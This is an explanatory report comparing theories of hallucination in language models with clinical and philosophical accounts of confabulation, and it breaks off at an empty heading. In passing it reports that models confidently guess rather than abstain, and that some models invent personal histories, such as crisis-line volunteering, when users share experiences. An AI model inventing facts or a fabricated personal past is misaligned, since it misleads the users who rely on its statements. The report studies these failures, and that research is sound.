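# Theories of confabulation and hallucination in generative models

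## What do "hallucination" and "confabulation" mean?

Generative models are programs that produce new text, images or sound after training on large collections of existing material. Large language models, which generate the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, such as references to court cases or papers that don't exist. Researchers usually call these statements hallucinations, but some prefer confabulations, the clinical term for false memories that some patients with brain damage report in good faith.

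Several theories try to explain where these statements come from. Statistical accounts start from the limits on what any learner can extract from a finite body of text. The incentive account holds that models hallucinate because training and tests reward guessing over declining to answer. Control-failure accounts concern models that answer despite having an internal signal that they lack the answer. Multi-constraint accounts treat an output as the best compromise among several demands, only one of which is truth. Another group of theories borrows from the neuropsychology and philosophy of human confabulation. Some of the disagreement between these theories is about mechanism, but some is only about words, because researchers apply "hallucination" and "confabulation" to different sets of errors, and in one case to nearly opposite ones.

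### How a language model comes to answer

At bottom, a language model predicts the next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each word that could follow, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". To write, the program picks a next word at random in proportion to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. A number called the random seed fixes the random choices, so the same question with a different seed can get a different answer.

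Developers build a chatbot in two stages, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (2026) describes for life scientists. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across a huge amount of text. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given "She was born on", for example, it supplies a date. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example answers, human preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward.

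Assistants still invent answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report asking three assistants "What does PGGB stand for?" on 11 November 2025. All three gave wrong answers. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which does not match the letters, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange.

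None of the three models abstained, meaning that none declined to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstention is separate from calibration, which is agreement between the probabilities a model assigns to claims and how often those claims are true. Kalai and colleagues use the standard example of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. But a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is also perfectly calibrated, even though these forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Calibration also has stronger and weaker versions, and theorems about hallucination depend on which one they assume.

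### From sharpened faces to false statements

In its early use in computer vision, "hallucination" described an intended result. Baker and Kanade (1999), in *Hallucinating Faces*, described an algorithm that learned what frontal photographs of faces generally look like and used this to enlarge low-resolution ones, producing 16 to 64 times as many pixels from as few as two or three images. Its purpose was to fill in detail that the camera had not recorded, and they wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated".

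The word took on a negative sense when researchers began using it for unwanted detail. They applied it to captioning and object-detection systems that reported objects absent from the picture (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, *AI Hallucinations*, 2024), and to translation systems that produced a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the language-processing sense to 2019 research on how changes to an input sentence could make the translation unrelated to it. Summarisation researchers then adopted the term for anything in a summary that the source document does not support, whether or not it is true.

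All of these tasks have an input to check the output against. A chatbot answering a general question usually has no such document, and writers extended the word "hallucination" to cover false statements about the world. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Their search of 14 databases, up to October 2023, found 333 papers that defined the term, but the definitions were inconsistent and some contradicted each other.

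### Why clinicians proposed another word

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, but a language model has no senses. According to Maleki and colleagues, Østergaard and colleagues raised this objection in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* and also objected that the metaphor ties software faults to a symptom of serious mental illness, adding to the stigma that patients face. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued in *Hallucination or Confabulation?* that "confabulation" fits better because the model is making something up rather than perceiving something absent. In clinical use, confabulation refers to incorrect details in a narrative that the speaker does not recognise as incorrect. Benning (2023), in *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, distinguishes it from amnesia, which is a loss of memory with no attempt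 to fill the gap, and from delusion, which is a false belief about the external world.

Replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" removes the suggestion of perception but leaves other problems. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confabulation* that both terms are anthropomorphic and borrowed from psychiatry. Maleki and colleagues note that "confabulation" has its own links to mental illness, and prefer alternatives such as "fabrication". Smith and colleagues, who advocate "confabulation", concede that fewer people understand it. Sui and colleagues also observe that papers on language processing commonly use the two words interchangeably.

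De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, keep both words but apply them to different types of system. Speech-recognition software such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns sound into text, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke. They call this a hallucination, in a functional sense only, because it resembles a false perception. They call a chatbot's invented facts confabulations, unless the model is repeating an error from its training data, in which case they call it misinformed.

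### Contradicting the prompt, contradicting the world

The word "hallucination" covers two different errors, usually called failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality. An output is unfaithful when it contradicts the text the model was given. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented news article in which a company, TechCorp, reports revenue of $2.1 billion against analysts' expectations of $2.3 billion, and a summary that says TechCorp exceeded expectations. An output lacks factuality when it is false about the world. In their example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. An output can have either error without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a prompt containing the sentence "Google was founded in 2001" and an answer that gives the year as 1998, which is true but unfaithful to the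 prompt.

An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, causes more confusion because its meaning has drifted. Maynez and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, defined the terms for summaries. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For instance, one system wrongly combined terms from a news article into "Former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain, such as a year, even if the addition is correct. In *The Map of Misbelief*, by contrast, "extrinsic" describes output with no grounding in the model's training data. If a model gives a wrong birthday in reply to a question that comes with no document, the error is extrinsic in this second sense, but the 2020 definition does not apply. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points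 out that comparisons of results across hallucination benchmarks therefore partly reflect differences in definitions.

Liu and colleagues propose to make the standard explicit. Whoever judges an output y to an input x has to specify a reference world W (a document, a database, the facts of the real world), the part of W that bears on x, and a conflict policy P for cases where sources disagree. A truth function T then marks each claim c in the output as true, false or unknown, and

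y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

Suppose a prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a hallucination if the policy lets the prompt override general knowledge, but not if general knowledge takes priority. The scheme handles contradictions well, but it handles unsupported claims less well. A claim that the document neither confirms nor excludes is classed as unknown, and therefore not as a hallucination, unless the evaluator also stipulates that the document is complete. Maynez and colleagues would have counted it as a hallucination with or without that stipulation.

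### Opposite uses of "confabulation"

Some computer scientists use "confabulation" as a narrower term for one kind of error, but they don't all mean the same kind. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use it for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from faulty data. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this usage.

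Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, define a confabulation as a confident error that persists under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these brings out the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion" instead. So the sotorasib error, a textbook confabulation in 2024, is no confabulation at all by the 2026 definition. (Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.)

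The definitions overlap. The 2025 preprint *Why language models hallucinate* reports asking one model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, and telling it to respond only if it knew. The model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. These answers are arbitrary, and they also meet the stricter test of persistence if no rewording of the request produces the right date.

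| Answers to the same question, asked repeatedly and reworded | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong (sotorasib) | Confabulation | Semantic illusion, if the original answer was wrong |
| Always wrong, and different each time (the birthday) | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Always wrong in the same way (a misconception from the training data) | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |

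Kim and colleagues appeal to the clinical sense, in which the relevant memory is missing or cannot be retrieved. But de Boer and colleagues, who are psychiatry researchers, agree with the 2024 paper on the misconception.

In this report, "hallucination" is the broad term for a plausible statement or image detail, produced by a model, that is false or unsupported. It may contradict the prompt or the world. An abstention is never a hallucination, though the literature often leaves this distinction unclear. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. "Confabulation" means a false or ill-grounded account that a person gives sincerely, without intent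 to deceive. An ill-grounded statement lacks support from evidence, or from a process that would make it likely to be true, but it can still be true by luck. Where this report applies "confabulation" to a model, it specifies the sense.

### What a theory has to explain

Under any of these definitions, the errors are plausible and well formed. The PGGB answers are in good English and describe things an abbreviation might well stand for: a technical quantity, an investment fund and a purchase scheme.

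Hallucinations also cluster on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues note that language models seldom get a country's capital or Einstein's birthday wrong, while details that appear only once in the training data, such as a date in a single obituary, are a typical source of error. An exception is false references, which are a prominent kind of hallucination even though authors and publishers list the same book or article in many places.

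Models state these errors confidently, even when the prompt discourages guessing. Kalai and colleagues gave short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025 and told them the scoring rules, under which a model should answer only if it was more than 75% likely to be right (90% in another run). All four scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question.

Post-training reduces hallucinations. OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate*, which has the same title as the preprint, reports that GPT-5 produces significantly fewer of them, especially when it reasons before answering, but that they still occur.

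Hallucination rates differ greatly between models of similar ability. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more right than GPT-5-mini, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026), 57 models had to classify microbes with invented names and could reply "NA". Their hallucination rates ranged from 0.5% to 92%. This partly reflects differences in the models' ability, but the best result came from gpt-5-nano, a small model, and the full GPT-5 did slightly worse at 2.5%.

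Finally, a model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it can produce the right one. In the sotorasib example, sampling again is enough to get the right answer. The wording of a question can also cause such errors. De Boer and colleagues remark that both people and language models may answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though the people who do so generally know that the ark was Noah's.

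## Why do some people with brain damage confabulate?

In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients, many of them heavy drinkers, who could no longer form new memories and told false stories about what they had been doing. Clinicians have since proposed at least seven explanations for such stories. Some involve steps that a language model also performs, such as producing a candidate answer, but others rely on a sense of time or emotional wishes.

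### Two patients, two kinds of confabulation

Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, studied 16 patients with severe amnesia at a hospital in Bern. One was a 58-year-old woman recovering from a burst aneurysm, which had damaged the orbitofrontal region of her brain, just above the eyes. She did not believe she was in a hospital. She would walk into another patient's room and say it was her living room. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, saying she had to look after her little boy. Her children were all adults, but she got upset when people told her so. But she made nothing up in formal memory tests. When the examiners asked her to recall a list of words, she was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list.

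Another patient, a 42-year-old woman who had been in a road accident, knew where she was and never told false stories in conversation. But on the word-list test she produced 37 words that were not on the list, while healthy people produce about one.

Michael Kopelman, a London neuropsychiatrist, proposed the usual names for this contrast in 1987. Spontaneous confabulation arises unprompted, while provoked confabulation is a false response to a question or test. He suggested that provoked confabulation may be a normal reaction to a weak memory, and that spontaneous confabulation may require frontal lobe damage as well as amnesia. Earlier writers had distinguished types of confabulation partly by content. As *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts, Berlyne separated "fantastic" confabulations from "momentary" ones, which draw on real memories and are given in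 answer to questions.

The evidence is mixed on whether these are two disorders or a severe and a mild form of one. Schnider and colleagues counted patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had at some point acted on a false story, for instance by packing a suitcase. Six of the 16 patients had. As a group, they produced no more false words on the list test than the other ten, and two of them were in the normal range. Three of the five patients with the most false words had never acted on a confabulation. This is hard to explain if one kind is a worse case of the other. But Kapur and Coughlan (1980), in *Confabulation and frontal lobe dysfunction*, reported a patient who at first produced both fantastic and momentary confabulations, and several months later only momentary ones. His scores on tests of frontal-lobe function improved over the same period, as expected if the fantastic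 kind were the severe form. However, he is a single case, and many things change during months of recovery.

The labels cause some of the trouble here. Schnider and colleagues used "provoked" for false words on a list, while others used it for false answers about the patient's life. Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012), in *Forms of confabulation*, therefore separated four forms:

- intrusions, which are false words in a memory test;
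- momentary confabulations, which are false answers to questions or remarks in conversation;
- behaviourally spontaneous confabulations, which patients act on while confused about where they are or what the date is;
- fantastic confabulations, such as one man's story that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter because he was a spy.

Among their 29 amnesic patients, intrusions did not correlate with any other form of confabulation. A theory can therefore be right about one form and wrong about another, and this seems to be true of several theories below.

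### Do patients invent answers to fill gaps?

The best-known explanation is that patients notice a gap in their memory and fill it to avoid embarrassment. On this account, only memory has failed, and inventing an answer is an ordinary way to hide the loss, whether or not the patient is aware of doing so. StatPearls, an online clinical reference, still gives gap-filling as the hypothesis in its archived entry on confabulation.

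If patients confabulate because of a general urge to fill gaps in memory, they should also answer questions that nobody could answer. Schnider and colleagues tested this with 30 questions, half of them about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" The examiner told patients only to answer as well as they could. On average, the spontaneous confabulators answered 3.2 of the 15 fake questions, the other amnesic patients 1.1 and healthy people 0.8. Nine of the 15 patients who took the test answered none of them. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and patients who produced more intrusions did not answer significantly more fake questions.

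This is good evidence that patients can confabulate without an indiscriminate urge to fill gaps. It is weaker evidence that gap-filling plays no part, because only five spontaneous confabulators took the test and two of them answered more fake questions than any healthy person did. Nahum and colleagues later used a similar questionnaire and found that a tendency to answer fake questions was associated with momentary confabulation. So although gap-filling does not explain why a patient packs a suitcase, it may explain some false answers in conversation.

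The kind of gap also seems to matter. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes patient C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). C entered hospital in the early 2000s but gave the year as 1976. After about ten weeks there, he said he had arrived two days ago. Kopelman gave him a set of questions that includes some to which the right reply is "I don't know". On those about his own past, C confabulated five times, against an average of two for healthy people. On those about general knowledge he confabulated only once, also against an average of two. One of his false answers was that he had been working as an aircraft technician the previous year, which had been true 30 years earlier. He filled that gap with an old memory. (A patient with frontal-lobe damage whom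 Kopelman classes as non-confabulating also scored five on the questions about his own past, so the raised score is not specific to confabulators.)

A more basic problem with the gap theory is that some confabulators don't have the memory gap it requires. Schnider and colleagues showed patients long series of pictures, shapes and invented words and asked them to spot repeats, with about 20 other items before each repeat. Spontaneous confabulators did about as well as other amnesic patients, and some performed normally. They had taken in the information, but something went wrong when they used it.

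### Faulty search and faulty checking

According to the source-monitoring theory of Marcia Johnson and colleagues, people have to work out whether they saw something, heard about it or imagined it, and when, because memories carry no reliable record of their source. If this judgement fails, a patient may mistake a daydream or a friend's story for an event in their own life. The theory predicts that confabulators will be worse than other amnesic patients at identifying where a memory came from. Nahum and colleagues report that Johnson's group compared one confabulating patient with non-confabulating patients in 1997 and found no such difference. A single patient is limited evidence, but the theory's main prediction has not yet been supported.

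Strategic-retrieval theories, including versions by Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice, Morris Moscovitch, and Asaf Gilboa, describe a longer process. A question may immediately bring a memory to mind, along with a feeling that it is right. If it doesn't, the person searches deliberately, using what they know to narrow down the possibilities. Before speaking, they check the result against the question and other things they know. For example, someone who remembers going to work yesterday may reject the memory when they recall that they retired ten years ago. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas et al., 2017) describes a version in which the early, unconscious feeling of rightness can attach to an irrelevant memory, or the later deliberate check can fail.

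This theory predicts errors outside autobiography too, because people need to search for and check anything they remember. Nahum and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Gilboa's group in which confabulating patients put more wrong details into fairy tales and Bible stories. This result favours a general failure of checking over any theory that concerns only the patient's own past.

There is less support for a broader version of the idea, that confabulation results from amnesia plus poor executive function (planning, flexibility and self-control). The spontaneous confabulators in Bern scored no worse than the other amnesic patients on standard frontal-lobe tests. Patients who produced more false words (intrusions) also tended to recall more real words after a delay (a correlation of 0.76) and to do better at naming words under time pressure (0.51). Schnider and colleagues suggest that these patients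 search their damaged memories more widely, so they find more right and more wrong answers. That is compatible with weak checking, which none of these frontal-lobe tests measures directly.

### A filter for the present

Schnider's theory, orbitofrontal reality filtering, places the failure earlier. Many memories come to mind that have nothing to do with the present, and the brain normally marks them as irrelevant before the person is aware of their content. If the brain fails to do this, an old memory feels like a current fact. The woman in Bern remembered having a small child to feed, and on this theory her brain had failed to mark that decades-old memory as irrelevant.

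The theory predicts a specific difficulty with telling "I have seen this" from "I have seen this just now". Schnider and colleagues tested for it with a repeated-recognition task:

1. Patients see a run of 120 pictures, each for two seconds. Eight of the pictures come up six times and the rest only once. For each picture, patients say whether they have already seen it in this run. They can do this by familiarity alone.
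2. An hour later they see the same pictures again, but a different eight now repeat. The examiner tells them to forget the first run and report only repeats within the new one. Every picture is now familiar, so familiarity no longer helps.

The score is the increase in false alarms, relative to correct detections (hits):

(false alarms₂ / hits₂) − (false alarms₁ / hits₁)

A patient with 4 false alarms and 40 hits in the first run, and 15 false alarms and 30 hits in the second, would score 15/30 − 4/40 = 0.4. Every spontaneous confabulator who took the task scored higher than all the other amnesic patients and all the healthy people. The other amnesic patients did no worse than the healthy group. The score had no significant relation to intrusions.

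The result is clear, but it comes from only five confabulators, and the mildest of them scored close to the other amnesic patients. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, reports that later studies found the same pattern and that individual patients stopped confabulating as they regained the ability to do the task. Recordings of electrical activity in healthy brains show a distinct response 200–300 milliseconds after an item is first shown in the second run, while the responses that accompany recognition come at 400–600 milliseconds. This timing is the main evidence that the filter works before deliberate checking could start.

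Schnider links the filter to extinction, the ability to stop expecting something that no longer happens. In one experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulators learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target stopped appearing on the first. Similarly, a retired psychiatrist in Schnider's care kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients, although there were never any.

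Schnider applies the theory only to confabulations that patients act on. Relatively few patients with momentary confabulations have a faulty filter. The task may also predict poorly among patients whose injuries have the same cause but whose amnesia varies in severity. The theory does not explain why most people with damage to this part of the brain never develop lasting confusion about reality.

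### A disturbed sense of time

Gianfranco Dalla Barba also thinks confabulators misplace things in time, but for a different reason. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) distinguish two ways of being aware of something. Someone can think of a pen as the one they bought last week and will use this afternoon, or simply as a pen. The first, which they call temporal consciousness, places a unique thing in a personal past, present and future. They argue that it still operates in confabulators but goes wrong, so patients mistake habits and repeated events for single episodes.

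Dalla Barba and La Corte give the example of a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff syndrome. Asked how her illness began, she said that she had had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, and that her mother had called the doctor. The story is ordinary, and only her age shows that it is false. The theory predicts that most confabulations will be plausible like this one, and that they will concern the present and future as well as the past. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, bizarre or fantastic stories made up less than 5% of confabulations, and patients also confabulated about what they were going to do next.

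Dalla Barba and La Corte also hold that temporal consciousness depends on the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. Their theory therefore predicts that patients who have lost the hippocampus on both sides will be amnesic but will not confabulate, because they have no temporal consciousness left to go wrong. They cite a review of 79 confabulators, none of whom had damage to the hippocampus. Schnider disagrees, and says that some confabulators have maximal damage there. A well-documented confabulator with no working hippocampus would refute Dalla Barba's prediction. Other evidence is less decisive, because both theories predict plausible stories based on old habits.

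### Wishes, and combinations of faults

Aikaterini Fotopoulou's motivational theory is mainly about the content of confabulations. Confabulating patients often describe themselves as healthier, busier or better loved than they are. Fotopoulou proposes that once amnesia has weakened control over memory, wishes bias what comes to mind. The theory therefore predicts that false memories will be more pleasant than the truth. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* cites two studies that found such a bias in patients.

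There are also many unpleasant confabulations. One of Nahum's patients believed that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were visiting him regularly. *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* found that pleasant emotion had no effect on the filter. Wishes may therefore influence which false story a patient tells without explaining why the patient believes it.

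Metcalf, Langdon and Coltheart propose a two-factor model, in which a fault in memory supplies the false content and a fault in evaluation lets the patient accept it. Neither fault should be enough on its own. A patient with only the memory fault would have odd memories but dismiss them, and a patient with only the evaluation fault would have little false content to accept. This fits the fact that many amnesic patients don't confabulate. But the model is more of a framework than a rival to the other theories, because wishes or misdated habits could supply the content, and a faulty filter or a failed check could let the patient accept it. To test the model, researchers would have to measure the two faults separately in the same patients.

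### What a treatment trial adds

A few weeks of practice should not restore the ability to check memories if brain damage has destroyed it. Triviño and colleagues studied 20 confabulating patients. They treated ten immediately and put the other ten on a three-week waiting list, but five of those left hospital before their treatment began. In each of nine sessions, a patient learned 12 items, such as words, pictures or facts about the therapist, and recalled them immediately and again after ten minutes. The therapist then went through every error, showing the original material again so that the patient could not dispute the correction, and told patients to think before answering and to give no answer rather than guess.

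| Average number of responses | Treated: before | Treated: after | Waiting: before | Waiting: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The patients improved by replacing false answers with correct ones, not by staying silent more often. Even before treatment, they had left more than a third of the items unanswered, which fits poorly with the gap-filling theory. The improvement extended to daily life. All ten treated patients had been acting on their confabulations, and afterwards relatives and therapists reported this of only one.

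Triviño and colleagues conclude that the later checking processes survive the injury but are not triggered. They suggest that several memories normally compete, and the resulting doubt prompts a check. In confabulators, one memory dominates without competition, so doubt does not arise. Results from other tests support this. The 15 patients who eventually had the treatment still scored poorly on learning and recall afterwards, but their intrusions in free recall fell from 11.8 to 5.4.

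The trial was small, the comparison group got no alternative therapy, and allocation was not random, since some patients were assigned to a group by where they lived. The treatment also trained attention, memory search and self-checking together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. Still, a fall of nearly three quarters in three weeks is hard to reconcile with a permanent loss of checking. The result is weaker evidence about Schnider's filter, which the trial did not measure and which most patients recover in time anyway.

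### Which theories carry over to language models?

The division between producing a memory and checking it applies fairly easily to language models. Next-word prediction produces the answer, and a base model has no separate stage at which it could reject the result. Developers can add something like this stage, for example by training the model to reason before it answers or to abstain when unsure. A model could then fail as Triviño's patients did, by having the means to catch an error and not using them. Experiments on models' inner workings could test whether they have an internal signal comparable to the human feeling of rightness. Instruction alone seems to help models less than the full treatment helped patients. The four leading models of late 2025 described earlier kept guessing after being told that they would lose points for wrong answers.

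The gap-filling explanation also applies to models, though without the embarrassment, because training can reward a model for answering even when it lacks the information. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) compares prompts that refer the model to a nonexistent section with the questions that provoke confabulation in patients. The closest clinical equivalent is asking about a person who does not exist, such as "Princess Lolita", and most amnesic patients handled that question well.

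Source monitoring has only a partial counterpart in generative models. A model can mix up two documents in its prompt. But it ordinarily keeps no record of which training document a fact came from, so it never had the source-tracking ability that patients have lost or stopped using.

No one has identified a counterpart to reality filtering or temporal consciousness in generative models. Both theories assume a person with a continuing life, whose memories may or may not belong to the present. A model that names a former president as the current one superficially resembles patient C, who in the 2000s gave "that jolly joker, Carter" as president. But the model's training data may end before the change of president, in which case it has no newer fact to confuse with the old one. Kim and colleagues give this kind of missing information as a leading case of confabulation in models. It fits the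 gap-filling theory, and perhaps momentary confabulation, but not the spontaneous confabulators in Bern, some of whom stored new information normally.

The idea of motivated content also fits models poorly, because there is no evidence that a model invents things to comfort itself. Its inventions can still look motivated. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) describes models that make up a personal history, such as having volunteered on a youth crisis line, when a user shares an experience and asks for something similar in return. One reasoning model did this on about 40% of turns. The rate was close to zero on material that didn't invite such an exchange, and instructions could remove the behaviour. A story like that might suggest loneliness or a wish to be liked in a patient, but in a model it can be explained by the tendency of people in the training data to answer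 one personal story with another.

### Kopelman's typology applied to a reasoning model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a study from 2026, uses Kopelman's distinction to sort the errors of a language model. It takes three features from his descriptions of patients and finds a number to stand for each:

- For confident delivery, it uses the entropy of the model's word choices, which is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next word.
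- For elaborate storytelling, it uses a ratio that measures how much the model adds around its answer.
- For failed self-monitoring, it uses the gap between the confidence the model reports and its actual confidence.

Confident, elaborate and coherent inventions count as spontaneous, and briefer wrong answers count as provoked. The study applied these categories to 200 answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, gave to TriviaQA trivia questions. The researchers also labelled 50 of the answers by hand, and the automatic labels agreed fairly well with theirs (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

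With reasoning off, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but 66% of its responses were confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). The amnesic patients with more intrusions also recalled more real words, and the explanation may be similar. Searching a poor memory harder produces more correct answers and more false ones. We can probably infer little about larger models from this result, because they can answer far more of the questions correctly.

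"Spontaneous" means something different here from what it means in the clinic. All 200 responses followed a direct question, so all of the errors were literally provoked. Schnider and colleagues had already objected to this use of the word for patients, arguing that how elaborate a story is need not be related to whether anyone asked for it. They looked at whether patients acted on their stories, a test that doesn't apply to a model that only answers questions. The test would make more sense for AI agents, which can act on what they write. An agent that invented a meeting and then booked a room for it would be much more like the patient with the suitcase.

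### False-memory tests on language models

Healthy people have false memories too, and psychologists routinely produce them with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott task. Participants study a list such as "bed, rest, awake, tired, dream", and many later remember the word "sleep", which was not on it. A common explanation is that people store the gist of the list and "sleep" fits the gist.

When language models are given the task, the results depend on the kind of model. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that larger language models almost never accept the missing word, while the people in its comparison accept it 70% of the time. Smaller models make more mistakes than larger ones. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) tested an embedding model, which represents each word as 1,024 numbers rather than writing text. Words with related meanings have similar numbers, and the test counted a word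 as remembered if its numbers were close enough to those of the words on the list. When the cut-off was set to exclude every unrelated word, the model falsely recognised 58.3% of the missing words, compared with about 55% for people.

The match with the human rate is weak evidence, because it depends on the cut-off and might change with another embedding model. The contrast between the two experiments is more informative. The embedding test used only closeness in meaning, and by that measure "sleep" belongs on the list. A language model with the list in its prompt can compare "sleep" with the exact words, so the task is more like checking a document than remembering one. The large models' near-perfect scores therefore don't show how well a model would do when it answers from its training, with no list to check.

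## What makes a statement a confabulation rather than an error?

Clinical theories explain how a damaged brain produces false stories, but they mostly take for granted which stories count as confabulations. Philosophers have tried to define the term, which is difficult because an ordinary mistake is also false and sincere. They disagree about whether the fault in a confabulator's claim is that it is false, that nothing supports it, that it has the wrong origin, or that an unreliable process produced it.

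### False memories

Most clinical definitions of confabulation require a statement to be both false and sincere. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) collects several, including Fotopoulou's definition of confabulations as "false memories produced without conscious knowledge of their falsehood". This definition is too broad because it also covers anyone who sincerely misremembers a phone number.

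It also leaves out cases that seem to belong. Hirstein (2009, *Introduction*) imagines a patient with Korsakoff syndrome who correctly says that it is Tuesday, but who got the day wrong the last four times someone asked and whose memory has not improved since. Bernecker adds a hypochondriac who, with little or no evidence, seems to remember having had thyroid cancer, and who did have it, although no doctor detected it. Philosophers call confabulations that are true by luck veridical confabulations.

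Confabulations that happen to be true are rare, and Michaelian (2018), in *Confabulating as Unreliable Imagining*, allows that a definition based on falsity may be good enough for most clinical purposes. But if the same faulty process can produce both true and false answers, falsity is a symptom of confabulation rather than what defines it.

### Claims the speaker should have doubted

Hirstein replaces falsity with lack of support. On his definition, a person called Jan confabulates that p if and only if:

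1. she claims that p, in words or by other means such as pointing or drawing;
2. she believes that p, so she isn't lying;
3. her thought that p is ill-grounded;
4. she does not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. she should know that it is ill-grounded;
6. she is confident that p.

The third and fourth conditions correspond to the two faults in the two-factor model, bad content and failed checking. The fifth means that Jan would not make the claim if her checking processes were working properly. Since the list doesn't mention memory, it also covers blind patients who insist that they can see, and split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. If a split-brain patient closes his eyes and holds a key in his left hand, he may confidently call it a pen or a lighter, because the hemisphere that controls speech has no information about the key.

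Bernecker objects to three of the conditions. The fourth is too weak, because someone can believe that her claim is baseless without *knowing* it. Requiring that Jan not even believe it easily fixes this.

The fifth condition, that people should have known better, is harder to defend. In one experiment, a hypnotist suggested to people that one of their arms belonged to someone else and told them to forget the suggestion. When asked why they weren't using that arm, they said, for example, that it was stuck or paralysed. They seem to be confabulating, but they had no way of finding out where the feeling came from, so it is odd to say that they should have known better. The same applies to healthy people who give false reasons for everyday choices. Hirstein could require only that people should know under normal conditions. But healthy people often can't detect their own biases and stereotypes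 under normal conditions either, and Hirstein presumably doesn't want to call all of those confabulations.

Bernecker considers his objection to the third condition the most serious. Suppose Jill learns that John F. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, and her friends then trick her with convincing evidence that it was 1964. She still remembers the right year, but she can't answer the new evidence, so her belief is no longer justified. Memories can therefore be ill-grounded too. Michaelian has a good reply. Remembering gives a belief some initial support, which later evidence can cancel, whereas a confabulation never has that support. Bernecker also argues that some confabulations are justified because they fit well with everything else the patient believes. This works only if coherence is enough for justification, and Hirstein requires a reliable process as well. So the fifth condition is probably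 the weak point of Hirstein's definition.

### No link to the past

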